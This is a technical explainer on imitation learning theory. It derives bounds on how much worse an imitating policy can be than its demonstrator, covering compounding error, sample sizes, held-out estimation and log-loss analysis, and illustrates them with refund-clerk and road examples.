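# How much worse than its demonstrator can an imitating policy be?

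## Stating a guarantee relative to the demonstrator

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by copying a person or another system. Engineers have trained self-driving vehicles this way since the late 1980s, and training a language model to predict the next word of human text has the same mathematical form. It suits tasks that are easier to show than to define. The usual reasons for using it, as listed in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026), are that the score a system ought to maximize may be unknown, hard to specify or too sparse to be practical.

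The demonstrator is the person or system whose actions a learner copies. If the learner copies because there is no score to optimize, there is also no score for grading the resulting policy. Imitation learning theory therefore offers a relative guarantee that the learner's expected harm is at most the demonstrator's plus a term that depends on how closely the learner matches the demonstrator. Many papers call the demonstrator an "expert", though the mathematics doesn't require expertise. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, stress that their expert can follow any policy and need not be optimal.

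### States, runs and costs

A run is a sequence of T decisions, where T is the horizon. Before each decision, the environment is in some state. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action or a probability for each action. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. The demonstrator and the imitator are both policies acting in the same environment.

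Each action in each state has a cost, C(s, a), which stands for whatever is bad about taking it there, harm included. Papers that speak of reward mean the negative of this. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, scale the cost of one step to lie between 0 and 1 and write J(π) for the expected total cost of a run under policy π:

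J(π) = T × (average of C(s, a) over the states and actions that occur when π itself is in control)

A policy's action helps determine the next state, whereas a program that mislabels a photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. Every policy therefore has its own state distribution, the frequency with which each state turns up when that policy acts. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that this makes errors compound under ordinary supervised training, and they derived a bound on the extra cost that grows with the square of the horizon.

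For example, a clerk handles refund requests in sessions of 100 decisions, so T = 100. Each decision has a cost between 0 (nothing wrong) and 1 (as bad as one decision can be). The clerk is the demonstrator, with an expected cost of 2 per session. On the states that the clerk's own work produces, a policy trained on the clerk's records picks a different action from the clerk at a rate of 0.001 per step. This disagreement rate, ε, amounts to one differing decision in every ten sessions on average.

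Two clerks can have the same expected cost, J = 2, and behave very differently. One might make two thoroughly bad decisions in every session. Another might make no mistakes in 98 sessions out of 100 and make only thoroughly bad decisions in the other two.

### From the distance between runs to a bound on cost

The imitation gap is the imitator's expected total cost minus the demonstrator's. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) has the same term for the same difference, written in rewards and so with the order of subtraction reversed. Every guarantee relative to a demonstrator then has the form

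imitator's expected cost ≤ demonstrator's expected cost + a bound on the imitation gap

The first term on the right is a property of the demonstrator, so training cannot change it. In the example it is 2. The theory concerns only the second term.

The simplest bound on the gap comes from looking at whole runs instead of single decisions. Let P be the probability distribution over complete runs when the demonstrator acts, and Q the distribution when the imitator acts. The probability of a run is the probability of its first state multiplied, for each step, by the policy's probability of the action taken and the environment's probability of the state that followed. The environment's factors are the same in P and Q, so any difference between the two distributions comes from how the policies choose actions, which is why an imitator can do without a model of its environment.

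The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the distance is 0.01, no event's probability differs by more than one percentage point between the two policies. The guarantee also uses the range, R, which is the largest possible difference in total cost between two runs. With 100 steps and a cost from 0 to 1 at each, R is 100.

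The derivation takes four steps. Let c(τ) be the total cost of run τ, and let m be the lowest total cost any run can have.

1. The gap is the sum, over all runs, of [Q(τ) − P(τ)] × c(τ).
2. Replacing c(τ) by c(τ) − m changes nothing, because P and Q both sum to 1 and the subtracted constant cancels. The new quantity lies between 0 and R.
3. Runs that are less likely under the imitator than under the demonstrator contribute zero or less to the sum. Dropping them can only make it larger.
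4. For the runs that remain, replace c(τ) − m by its maximum, R. What is left is R times the total of Q(τ) − P(τ) over all the runs that the imitator makes more likely, and that total is exactly the total variation distance.

So

imitation gap ≤ R × (total variation distance between the two distributions over runs)

If the distance in the refund example were 0.01 (a figure for illustration, which does not follow from ε = 0.001), the gap would be at most 100 × 0.01 = 1, and the imitator's expected cost at most 3. Whether the imitator comes anywhere near that ceiling depends on what the extra one percent of runs contain. Suppose there are only three kinds of session, and that sessions of one kind are alike whoever is acting:

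| Kind of session | Total cost | Clerk | Imitator A | Imitator B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless | 0 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Minor trouble | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Nothing but damage | 100 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Expected cost | | 2 | 3 | 2.05 |

Both imitators are at distance 0.01 from the clerk. Imitator A's gap equals the bound, so the bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Imitator B's gap is 0.05, a twentieth of the bound. The guarantee covers the worst that could happen in the runs where an imitator acts differently from the clerk.

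This is not deep mathematics. Foster and colleagues remark that their main theorem, which uses a different distance, would be trivial with total variation distance instead. The hard part is showing that the distance is small, since nobody can list all possible runs and compare their probabilities. Another of their inequalities can help. It says that the gap is at most R times the chance that, somewhere in a run, the two policies choose different actions in the same state. The reasoning is simplest when both policies are deterministic. If both start in the same state and the environment's random outcomes are the same for both, their runs are identical and have the same cost unless the policies disagree at some point, in which case the costs differ by at most R. The inequality still holds for a demonstrator who acts partly at random, but it can be very loose, because two independent draws from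 the same policy will often differ.

### Harms that nobody wrote down

The derivation uses only the cost function's range. The two policies and the environment determine P and Q, so the inequality holds for every cost function with range R, including one chosen after training. Ross and colleagues likewise assume that the learner may never observe the true cost, and they seek a bound that holds whatever that cost is. *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states a similar goal, an expected reward per step close to the demonstrator's on any reward signal between 0 and 1.

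Suppose the clerk's employer never thought to forbid copying one customer's address into another customer's file, so no rule mentions it and no training signal penalizes it. The clerk does it in one session in a million. Define a cost that is 1 if this happens during the session and 0 otherwise, so that R = 1. At a distance of 0.01, the imitator does it in at most 0.010001 of its sessions. The bound therefore covers a harm that nobody thought to forbid. But it is loose enough to let the imitator do it about ten thousand times as often as the clerk, which matters a great deal for rare and severe harms.

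Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also treat the case where the true reward belongs to a known class, such as all weighted sums of some chosen features. The imitator then only needs to match the demonstrator's average on every reward in the class. This weaker kind of closeness is often easier to achieve, but it protects only against harms that the class can express. If no feature registers misplaced addresses, an imitator can match the demonstrator on every feature and still misplace many addresses. A learned reward, a single score fitted to human judgments or other data, is narrower still.

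"Every cost function" here means every cost that depends only on what happens in the run, including the order of events, and not on who was acting. For example, the cost can be high when a clerk deletes a backup and later the original, even if neither deletion would do much damage alone. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) makes independence from who is acting an explicit condition for its strongest results. An environment is fair in this sense if an action has the same effect whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. Customers who invent claims once they learn that a machine is answering would break this condition, and the comparison with the human clerk would fail even if the imitator copied perfectly.

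The bound also requires the cost to have a finite range R. If one run can be worse than another without limit, R is infinite and the bound is vacuous. Cohen and colleagues object to this requirement in earlier work, and bound the probability of a bad event directly, without assuming anything about how bad it is.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The bound holds whether or not the demonstrator is any good. If the demonstrator is a clerk with an expected cost of 40 per session, the imitating policy's expected cost is at most 40 plus the gap. Anyone relying on the guarantee has to estimate the demonstrator's expected cost separately, and the error in a careless estimate can be larger than anything gained from faithful copying.

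The total variation bound also limits how much better than its demonstrator an imitator can be. The same four steps work with P and Q exchanged, so the imitator's expected cost cannot fall below the demonstrator's by more than R times the distance. At a distance of 0.01, the refund policy's expected cost lies between 1 and 3. A policy with an expected cost of 0.1 would have to be at least 0.019 away from the clerk. Because this kind of guarantee relies on the policy staying close to the demonstrator, it cannot give a user a system that is much better.

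The guarantee can also be true but useless. No session in the example costs more than 100, so once the distance reaches 0.98, the ceiling of 2 + 98 = 100 adds no information. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that such bounds may be vacuous when no policy available to the learner comes close to the demonstrator's distribution over runs. J is also an average over many runs, so a low expected cost does not guarantee a low cost in the next session.

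### What to settle before using the bound

A user has to fix three things first: whose cost counts, over what horizon, and on whose states someone has measured the error.

The inequality holds for every cost function, but the first term on its right-hand side, the demonstrator's expected cost, depends on which one is used. The clerk's expected cost of 2 might be the company's figure, which counts money paid out in error. If customers count honest claims refused, the same clerk might have an expected cost of 15. The imitator's ceiling for customers is then 15 plus the gap, not 2 plus the gap. The range of the cost, R, can also differ, which is why Foster and colleagues keep it separate from the horizon. If all that matters is whether one particular failure occurs during the session, R is 1 however many steps there are.

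The guarantee covers only the T steps of a run, so J omits any harm that appears after the last step unless the cost function assigns it to an earlier one. Longer runs also raise the ceiling. With a cost of up to 1 per step, doubling T doubles R, and the distance between the two distributions can grow as well because the policies have more steps in which to diverge. Some runs may never end. Cohen and colleagues point out that the formal work before theirs assumed a task that restarts, which fits a learner that gets a new car after every crash but not one that has only one car.

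The disagreement rate of 0.001 is an average over states that arise when the clerk is at work. It doesn't measure what the imitator does in states the clerk never brings about, such as the dispute that follows a refund sent to the wrong account. An imitator could agree with the clerk 999 times in 1,000 on the clerk's states and disagree every time once it has caused such a dispute. Ross and colleagues therefore give separate theorems for error on the demonstrator's states and error on the learner's own, and the same ε leads to different bounds in the two. Recorded demonstrations can be used to measure only the first kind of error. Measuring the second requires running the imitator and asking the demonstrator what the right action would have been in the resulting states.

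## Computing the bound from recorded demonstrations

Recorded demonstrations are enough to measure the disagreement rate on the demonstrator's own states, and that rate alone gives a ceiling on the imitator's cost. With a cost between 0 and 1 per step, the bound that Ross and Bagnell derived is

imitation gap ≤ T² × ε

For the refund policy, T is 100 and ε is 0.001, so the gap is at most 10 and the imitator's expected cost is at most 2 + 10 = 12 per session. Under this bound, a policy that agrees with the clerk on 99.9% of decisions could still have six times the clerk's expected cost.

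### Why the horizon enters twice

The proof is easiest when both policies are deterministic. The clerk works through a session, and at each step someone notes what the imitator would have done in the state the clerk has reached, without ever letting the imitator act.

1. Let ε_t be the chance that the two choices differ at step t. The disagreement rate ε is the average of these chances, so they add up to Tε.
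2. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. A session therefore contains a disagreement with probability at most Tε, which is 0.1 for the refund policy.
3. Only sessions with a disagreement can add to the gap, and, as before, each adds at most the range of the cost, here T.
4. The gap is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε.

One factor of T counts the steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other counts the steps over which that mistake can do damage. The bound is pessimistic because step 3 assumes the imitator never recovers after its first disagreement, but the clerk's records provide no basis for assuming that it does.

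If the total cost has a different range R, then R replaces T in step 3 and the bound becomes R × Tε. For the misplaced address, where R is 1, the imitator's chance of making the mistake in a session is at most the clerk's chance plus 0.1.

The gap can never exceed T, so the theorem gives no information once ε reaches 1/T. For sessions of 100 decisions, that happens at 99% agreement with the demonstrator, which would be excellent accuracy in most classification problems.

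### A road with no way back

A simple example shows that a less cautious proof could not remove the square. A vehicle drives along a road for T steps. The demonstrator always stays on the road and has a cost of zero. The imitator steers in the same way, except that at each step on the road it goes over the edge with probability ε and cannot get back. Every step off the road costs 1, including the step on which the vehicle leaves it. Since the demonstrator is always on the road, the disagreement rate on its states is exactly ε.

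The imitator leaves the road at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and T − t + 1 costly steps follow. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use the same sum to explain informally where the T² comes from. It works out to

expected steps off the road = T − (1 − ε) × [1 − (1 − ε)^T] / ε

At ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this is about 4.9. Longer runs at the same disagreement rate give:

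| Steps in the run (T) | Expected steps off the road | Share of the run | Ceiling T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 4.9% | 10 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 9.4% | 40 |
| 400 | 70.5 | 17.6% | 160 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 37% | 1,000 |

Doubling the number of steps from 50 to 100, or from 100 to 200, multiplies the damage by almost four. The growth slows only when a large share of runs already end off the road.

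Now suppose the verge is flat and the imitator steers straight back after each mistake. A mistake then lasts one step, and the expected total over 100 steps is about 0.1 instead of 4.9. The demonstrator's records and ε are the same for both roads, so a user can't tell from the data which road the imitator is on.

The steep road stays at about half the ceiling because mistakes come, on average, halfway through the run. Ross and Bagnell constructed an example that comes closer. As Ross and colleagues report it, the imitator's cost there is

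J(imitator) = (1 − εT) × J(demonstrator) + T²ε

This is the cost of a policy that, with probability εT, incurs the maximum cost at every step and otherwise does as well as the demonstrator. A policy can have this cost if all its disagreement with the demonstrator is on the first decision. An imitator that gets a tenth of its first decisions wrong and makes no other mistakes on the demonstrator's states has an average disagreement rate of 0.001 over 100 steps. If the demonstrator's cost is zero, the gap is exactly T²ε. With the clerk's cost of 2, the formula gives 0.9 × 2 + 10 = 11.8, just under the guarantee of 12.

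The average disagreement rate doesn't show when the mistakes occur, and a user who knows more about their timing can get a tighter bound. If the rate is at most ε at every step, the proof can count damage only from the first mistake onwards, and the bound falls to εT(T + 1)/2, or 5.05 for the refund policy.

Ross and colleagues also cite an earlier example, which Kääriäinen gave in 2006, about predicting a sequence one item at a time. During training, the program receives the correct previous item as its input. In use, it receives its own previous output. An error rate of ε in training can then lead to an expected number of mistakes, over a sequence of length T, of

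T/2 + 1/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / 4ε

This formula applies to a sequence with two possible values if each slip switches the program from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so that a second slip repairs the first. This is more forgiving than the steep road, but the formula still gives 4.7 mistakes in 100 items at ε = 0.001, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't carry over.

### Demonstrators who act partly at random

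Ross and Bagnell assumed a deterministic demonstrator, and few human clerks would qualify. Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, worked on the same problem at the same time without that assumption. Their conditions are:

- The imitator is deterministic, though its rule may change from step to step.
- At every step, and not just on average, the imitator's choice differs from the action that the demonstrator actually took with probability at most ε. The states are the demonstrator's.
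- The reward depends only on the state and lies between 0 and a maximum, Rmax.
- The number of possible actions is finite. The number of states need not be.

Under these conditions they proved that the gap is at most 2√ε × T² × Rmax.

The square root comes from sorting states by how predictable the demonstrator is. A state is settled if the demonstrator takes the imitator's action there with probability at least 1 − ε₁, where ε₁ is a chosen threshold. At any step, the unsettled states have a total probability of at most ε/ε₁, since otherwise the error rate would exceed ε. With Rmax = 1, the settled states add at most ε₁T² to the gap, and the unsettled ones add at most (ε/ε₁)T². Setting ε₁ = √ε minimizes the total, giving 2√ε × T².

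For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 632, even though no gap can exceed 100. A smaller bound holds under the same conditions. Rajaraman and colleagues proved a bound of T²ε for any demonstrator, where ε is the average total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities on the demonstrator's states. For a deterministic imitator, that distance is the probability that the demonstrator takes a different action, which is the error rate that Syed and Schapire use. Their conditions therefore already give T²ε, and the refund policy's upper bound of 12 holds even if the clerk is not perfectly consistent.

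Syed and Schapire's second theorem shows that if the demonstrator's expected reward is within Δ of the best possible, the gap is at most 4ε × T³ × Rmax + Δ. Because this upper bound depends on ε rather than √ε, they concluded that good demonstrators are easier to imitate and require fewer demonstrations. But the √ε upper bound was loose. The T²ε bound holds for any demonstrator, good or bad, so comparing the two upper bounds no longer supports their conclusion.

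The intuition they offer for the theorem is still sound. Suppose an optimal demonstrator tosses a coin between two actions. Both must be optimal, so an imitator that always picks the same one does no harm, although it disagrees with the record half the time. If the clerk opens letters with "Dear" or "Hello" at random, a deterministic imitator can't get its disagreement rate on those decisions below one half, and T²ε becomes too large to be useful even if the disagreement does no harm. Anyone computing the bound can count the two greetings as one action, as long as the choice affects neither the cost nor what the customer does next.

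An imitator that also chooses at random could match the clerk's action probabilities exactly, making the total variation distance zero. That distance is hard to measure because each record contains one action, not the probabilities behind it. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that, even with a single state, the estimated probabilities approach the true ones only at a rate of √(|A|/N), where |A| is the number of actions and N the number of runs. For a deterministic demonstrator, the corresponding error falls as 1/N. They recover this faster rate, up to a logarithmic factor, for demonstrators who act at random by not using total variation.

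### Tasks with no last step

A vehicle in daily service has no natural T. A common substitute is discounting, which multiplies a cost t steps in the future by γ^t for some γ below 1. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, proved the discounted counterpart of T²ε. If the reward for each step lies between −Rmax and Rmax, then

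imitation gap ≤ 2Rmax / (1 − γ)² × (average total variation distance between the policies' actions on the demonstrator's states)

Their proof starts with the differences in action, which lead the imitator to different states. The two state distributions are at most γ/(1 − γ) times as far apart as the actions are on average. Adding the difference in the actions themselves raises the factor to 1/(1 − γ) for state-action pairs. The total discounted reward is the average reward per step times 1/(1 − γ), so the bound includes a second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

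Subtracting ½ from every cost leaves the gap unchanged, so costs between 0 and 1 correspond to Rmax = ½. For deterministic policies with γ = 0.99 and a disagreement rate of 0.001, the bound on the gap is again 10. The disagreement rate must also be computed with the discounted weights, so early states count for more.

An example in Xu, Li and Yu (2020), *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, shows that the square is necessary here as well. A single decision at the start leads to one of two states, and the system stays there forever. The reward per step is 1 in the good state and −1 in the other. The demonstrator chooses the good state with probability 0.9 and the imitator with probability 0.85. At γ = 0.99, the gap is 9.9 and the total variation bound is 10.

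The same paper has a bound based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a different measure of how far apart two distributions are, which ordinary maximum-likelihood training reduces. This bound contains a square root and gives about 295 in this example, more than the largest possible gap of 200. A better analysis of the log loss used in training removes much of this looseness.

### How many recorded runs it takes

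The road example and the two older ones start from a policy with a given ε, without showing that training would produce such a policy. Rajaraman and colleagues note that in Ross and Bagnell's example, behavior cloning has no gap after a single recorded run. They therefore asked how small a gap any learner can guarantee from N recorded runs.

The setting has a finite number of states, |S|, and a deterministic demonstrator. The imitator repeats the recorded action wherever the N runs contain one for that state and step, and acts arbitrarily otherwise, so it can only err in a state that every run missed at that step. If a state has probability p at a given step, all N runs miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, so it adds at most p(1 − p)^N to the expected disagreement rate at that step. This product is small for every p, because the runs rarely miss a common state and a rare state adds little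 to the rate even when they miss it. Its maximum is below 4/(9N). Summing over the states gives an expected ε of at most 4|S|/(9N), so by the T²ε theorem the expected gap is at most of order |S|T²/N.

If the clerk's work had 500 distinct states, bringing this bound on ε down to 0.001 would take about 222,000 recorded sessions. The calculation treats every state as unrelated to every other. A learner that correctly handles a claim for $41 after seeing one for $40 needs far fewer sessions, but the theorem does not account for this kind of generalization.

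Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that no learner can guarantee a better bound than |S|T²/N across all environments, up to a constant factor. In their worst case, the demonstrator's action always leads to a fresh random state, and any other action leads to a dead end with no further reward. Most states are so rare that N runs will miss many of them, and the learner has to guess in those states.

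The result holds even for a learner that can ask the demonstrator what to do while it acts. If it departs from the demonstrator's action, it lands in the dead end and learns nothing more in that run. It therefore learns most by following the demonstrator throughout, which gives it the same data as a recorded run. Queries during training, as in DAgger, can help only in environments where the learner can still gain useful information after a mistake.

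A learner that knows how the environment responds to each action, for instance from an accurate simulator, can get a smaller bound with MIMIC-MD, a method from the same paper. It copies the recorded actions from half of the runs. In states that those runs miss, it picks actions that make the simulated frequencies of states and actions match those in the other half. With a deterministic demonstrator, the gap is at most of order |S|T^1.5/N. At T = 100, this reduces the factor that depends on T from 10,000 to 1,000.

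### Estimating the disagreement rate

These sample sizes are for the worst case. A user with a trained policy can instead measure its disagreement rate on runs not used in training.

The complication is that steps within a run are not independent. If the imitator misunderstands one customer, it may disagree with the clerk ten times in a row, and a session with an easy customer may contain no disagreement at all. Syed and Schapire observe that state-action pairs from the same step of separate runs are independent samples. Choosing the step at random in each run keeps the independence and gives an estimate of the average rate over all steps. The procedure is:

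1. Set aside complete runs by the demonstrator before training starts, and don't use them to tune or select the policy.
2. Pick one step at random from each run, with every step equally likely.
3. Give the imitator the state at that step and compare its action with the recorded one.
4. Count the disagreements and compute an upper confidence limit for ε.

If the true disagreement rate is ε, the chance of seeing no disagreements in m samples is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Xu and colleagues (2020) use this inequality to bound the error of a policy that fits all its training data. Setting this bound to 5% gives ε ≈ 3/m, so about 30,000 sampled steps without a disagreement support ε ≤ 0.0001 at 95% confidence. The gap in the refund example is then at most 100² × 0.0001 = 1, and the imitator's expected cost is at most 3.

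A few disagreements raise the limit but don't invalidate the test. With three in 30,000, the 95% limit on ε is about 0.00026, and the gap is at most 2.6. Selecting the best of several policies on the same held-out runs also raises the limit. For ten candidates, a simple correction is to test each at a 0.5% error level instead of 5%. If the selected policy has no disagreements, the limit on ε is then 0.00018, and the gap is at most 1.8.

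Testing one policy this way takes 30,000 sessions, and the number grows with the square of the horizon. For runs of 1,000 steps, showing that the gap is at most 1 would take 3 million. If the records contain whole runs, far fewer are enough. The proof of T²ε uses ε only to limit the chance that a run contains any disagreement, and a user can estimate that chance directly by comparing every step of each held-out run and counting the runs with at least one disagreement. If 300 complete sessions contain no disagreement, the chance of one in a new session is at most about 1% at 95% confidence. Multiplying by the maximum damage of 100 gives the same bound of 1 on the gap. This still takes 30,000 comparisons, but only a hundredth of the sessions. Sampling one step per run remains the right method when the records are isolated decisions from many different sessions.

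### Recognizing compounding error

A policy with compounding error typically has a low error rate on held-out demonstrations but performs badly when it runs. On the steep road with T = 1,000, the imitator agrees with the demonstrator on 99.9% of held-out steps but spends 37% of its own time off the road. More held-out data will not expose the problem, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the error on the demonstrator's states.

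Letting the imitator act in a setting where its mistakes do no harm will show whether they compound. The most direct check is to plot average cost against step number. On the steep road, the chance of being off the road rises from 0.1% at the first step to 9.5% at the hundredth, whereas on the flat verge it stays near 0.1%. Another check is to vary the length of the run. When the length doubles, the excess cost roughly doubles if mistakes are isolated and can nearly quadruple if they compound. If the true cost isn't known at every step, both checks can use a visible stand-in, such as complaints or a reviewer's verdict on a sample of sessions.

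An imitator can also perform poorly after a good held-out score because the environment has changed since the recordings. For example, customers may be making different claims this year. The user can test for this by having the demonstrator work some new sessions alongside the imitator. If the clerk's own cost has risen from 2 to 6, the new conditions explain at least part of the poor performance.

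## Removing the extra horizon factor by a better analysis

The T²ε bound is the best possible, up to a constant factor, if we know only the disagreement rate ε, but we can get a better bound if we also know how the policy was trained. Foster and colleagues showed that behavior cloning can have a guarantee that grows with T instead of T², without querying the demonstrator. Their bound uses the number of recorded runs, n, instead of ε, and it depends on the training loss and the set of policies training chooses from.

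### Log loss and the probability of a whole run

Log loss scores an imitator by the probability p it gave to the action the demonstrator took. The loss is log(1/p), using the natural logarithm, so it is 0.01 when p is 0.99, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The imitator is trained to minimize the sum of these losses over every step of every recorded run.

Much current practice already works this way. Language models learn to predict the next word by minimizing log loss. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) gives the same formula for agents that work at a command line and learn from a stronger model's recorded runs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems for robots and other machines, gives it for policies that output probabilities.

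The loss is computed one decision at a time, but minimizing it fits the distribution over whole runs. Taking the logarithm of a run's probability turns a product into a sum, and only the policy's terms in that sum differ between candidates. The policy with the lowest log loss is therefore the one that makes the recorded runs most probable, so minimizing log loss is maximum likelihood estimation.

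To express how close the fitted distribution Q comes to the demonstrator's distribution P, Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance, the sum over all runs of (√P − √Q)². It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no run in common. Suppose that training chooses from a finite set of |Π| policies and that the demonstrator's policy is in the set, which is the realizability assumption. A standard argument then limits the distance:

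1. Take a candidate policy at squared Hellinger distance h from the demonstrator. Over runs by the demonstrator, the average of √(Q/P) is 1 − h/2.
2. The n recorded runs are independent, so the average of the product of these ratios is (1 − h/2)^n, which is at most e^(−nh/2).
3. Training can prefer this candidate to the demonstrator's own policy only if the product is at least 1. A quantity that is never negative and has an average of e^(−nh/2) reaches 1 with at most that probability.
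4. There are |Π| candidates, so the chance that training picks any policy at distance h or more is at most |Π|e^(−nh/2). Setting this equal to a small error probability δ gives h = 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. The horizon does not appear in the argument because each data point is a whole run rather than a single decision.

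### From runs to cost for a deterministic demonstrator

The next part of the proof uses a measure of disagreement over a whole run. As the demonstrator works through a run, we also sample the imitator's action at each state. The run-level disagreement, ρ, is the probability that the two actions differ at least once. The imitation gap is at most R × ρ, by the earlier inequality for policies that disagree somewhere in a run.

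This measure is the same whichever policy is in control. The probability that a given run occurs under one policy and that the other policy picks the same action at every step is the product of the environment's probabilities, the first policy's action probabilities and the second policy's action probabilities. Swapping the policies doesn't change this product. Summing it over all runs gives the probability of complete agreement, so ρ doesn't change either.

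On the steep road, for example, with ε = 0.001 and T = 100, an observer riding with the demonstrator would find at least one disagreement with the imitator in 9.5% of runs. When the imitator drives, it leaves the road, also in 9.5% of runs. The per-step rate lacks this symmetry, so the older proof needed a factor of T to get from the demonstrator's states to the imitator's. Foster and colleagues describe using this symmetry as perhaps the most critical step in their proof.

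What remains is to connect ρ with the Hellinger distance. A deterministic demonstrator never produces a run that contains any action other than its own, so P is zero for all such runs. Each of them contributes (0 − √Q)² = Q to the squared Hellinger distance. Together they contribute the probability that the imitator, when in control, departs from the demonstrator at least once, and this is ρ. All other runs contribute zero or more, so ρ is at most the squared Hellinger distance. Foster and colleagues take a slightly different route that costs them a factor of 4, and their theorem reads

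imitation gap ≤ 4R × (squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over runs)

The direct argument shows that the 4 is unnecessary, but the figures below keep the published constant. Combined with the result for log loss, the theorem implies that with probability at least 1 − δ

imitation gap ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

For the refund policy, R is 100. If the log term is 20 and there are 10,000 recorded sessions, the gap is at most 8 × 100 × 20 / 10,000 = 1.6, and the imitator's expected cost is at most 3.6 per session. At 95% confidence, a log term of 20 allows for about 12 million candidate policies. A thousand times as many would raise the bound on the gap to only about 2.2. If the cost records only whether a particular failure occurs, R is 1 and the gap is at most 0.016, regardless of session length.

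### Why the T²ε example still stands

Ross and Bagnell's example still holds, because it shows how bad a policy with a given ε can be, while the new bound covers only the policies that training could have produced for a given n.

The older analysis bounded the gap in two steps. First, training on n runs achieves a disagreement rate of order log(|Π|/δ)/n, which is 0.002 in the refund example, ignoring constants. Second, the T²ε bound converts that rate into a gap of 20. Each step is tight by itself, as Foster and colleagues note, but the two are tight in opposite circumstances.

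Suppose the imitator misreads one kind of customer, who turns up in one session in 500, and disagrees with the clerk at every step of those sessions. Its disagreement rate ε is 0.002, and so is ρ, so the gap is at most 100 × 0.002 = 0.2. For the gap to reach 20 at the same ε, the disagreements would have to be spread out one to a session, across a fifth of all sessions. In that case, about 2,000 of the 10,000 recorded sessions would contain evidence against the policy, and training would not have chosen it.

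With n fixed, ε must therefore be smaller for longer runs. With a log term of 20 and 10,000 runs, the published constants limit ρ to 0.016. On the steep road, ρ is about Tε, so ε can be at most about 0.00016 for runs of 100 steps and half that for runs of 200. Doubling the run length then doubles the expected number of steps off the road, from about 0.8 to about 1.6, rather than quadrupling it.

All this assumes that the log term does not grow with T. It need not grow if a single policy serves every step of the run, because each step then supplies data about the same rule. If the learner fits a separate policy for each step, the number of candidates multiplies at every step, and the log term grows in proportion to T. The bound then behaves as follows:

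| | One policy shared across steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Range R stays fixed as T grows | does not grow with T | grows with T |
| Cost up to 1 at every step, so R = T | grows with T | grows with T² |

Suppose the clerk's work has 500 distinct states with two possible actions in each. If the same policy is used at every step, there are 2^500 deterministic policies, and the logarithm of that number is about 347. With a separate policy for each of 100 steps, the logarithm is about 34,657. At 95% confidence and with 10,000 sessions, the bound on the gap is 28 for a shared policy and 2,773 for separate policies. The second bound is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 100. The T² in the last cell agrees with Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound of order |S|T²/N for learners that treat every step separately.

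Foster and colleagues credit a 2021 paper by Rajaraman and others with a similar result for deterministic linear policies that share parameters. The algorithm in that paper directly minimizes run-level disagreement. Foster and colleagues extended the result to arbitrary sets of policies and to a loss that engineers already use.

### How much the loss itself contributes

The improvement comes more from the analysis than from the logarithm. If every candidate policy is deterministic and the demonstrator is one of them, a learner that minimizes disagreements with the demonstrator will find a policy that has none on the recorded runs. Foster and colleagues show that this policy has the same guarantee, up to a constant.

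The difference appears when training stops short of the minimum. If the learner leaves an average disagreement rate of 0.001 on the records, the gap can again be of order R × T × 0.001, or 10 for the refund policy. With log loss, a shortfall of 0.001 per run adds at most 8 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.8 to the bound. Part of this advantage arises only because log loss is summed over a run, while the disagreement rate is averaged over steps. A log-loss shortfall of 0.001 per step is 0.1 per run of 100 steps, which brings back the factor of T. Log loss has a firmer advantage with demonstrators who act partly at random, because it can fit their probabilities, which a count of disagreements cannot do.

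### The slower rate for random demonstrators

Estimates of a random demonstrator's action probabilities, as noted earlier, improve only as 1/√n. Foster and colleagues prove that the imitation gap inherits this slower rate, with a leading term of order

√(σ² × log(|Π|/δ) / n)

Here σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the expected cost. At each step, the expected remaining cost after the chosen action may differ from its average over all the actions the demonstrator might have chosen. σ² is the square of this difference, averaged over the demonstrator's runs and summed over the steps. The clerk's random choice between "Dear" and "Hello" adds nothing to σ². For a deterministic demonstrator, σ² is zero and the bound has its earlier form, apart from a factor of log n.

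One clerk tosses a coin at each of 100 decisions to choose between an action that costs 0 and one that costs 1, with no later effects. Each decision adds ¼ to σ², so σ² is 25. Another clerk tosses one coin at the start of the session and, on tails, works in a way that costs 1 at every step, so σ² is 2,500. With a log term of 20 and 10,000 sessions, the leading term is about 0.22 for the first clerk and 2.2 for the second, before constants. A further term of order R × log(n) × log(|Π|/δ)/n is about 1.8 for both, so for the first clerk it exceeds the leading term at this sample size.

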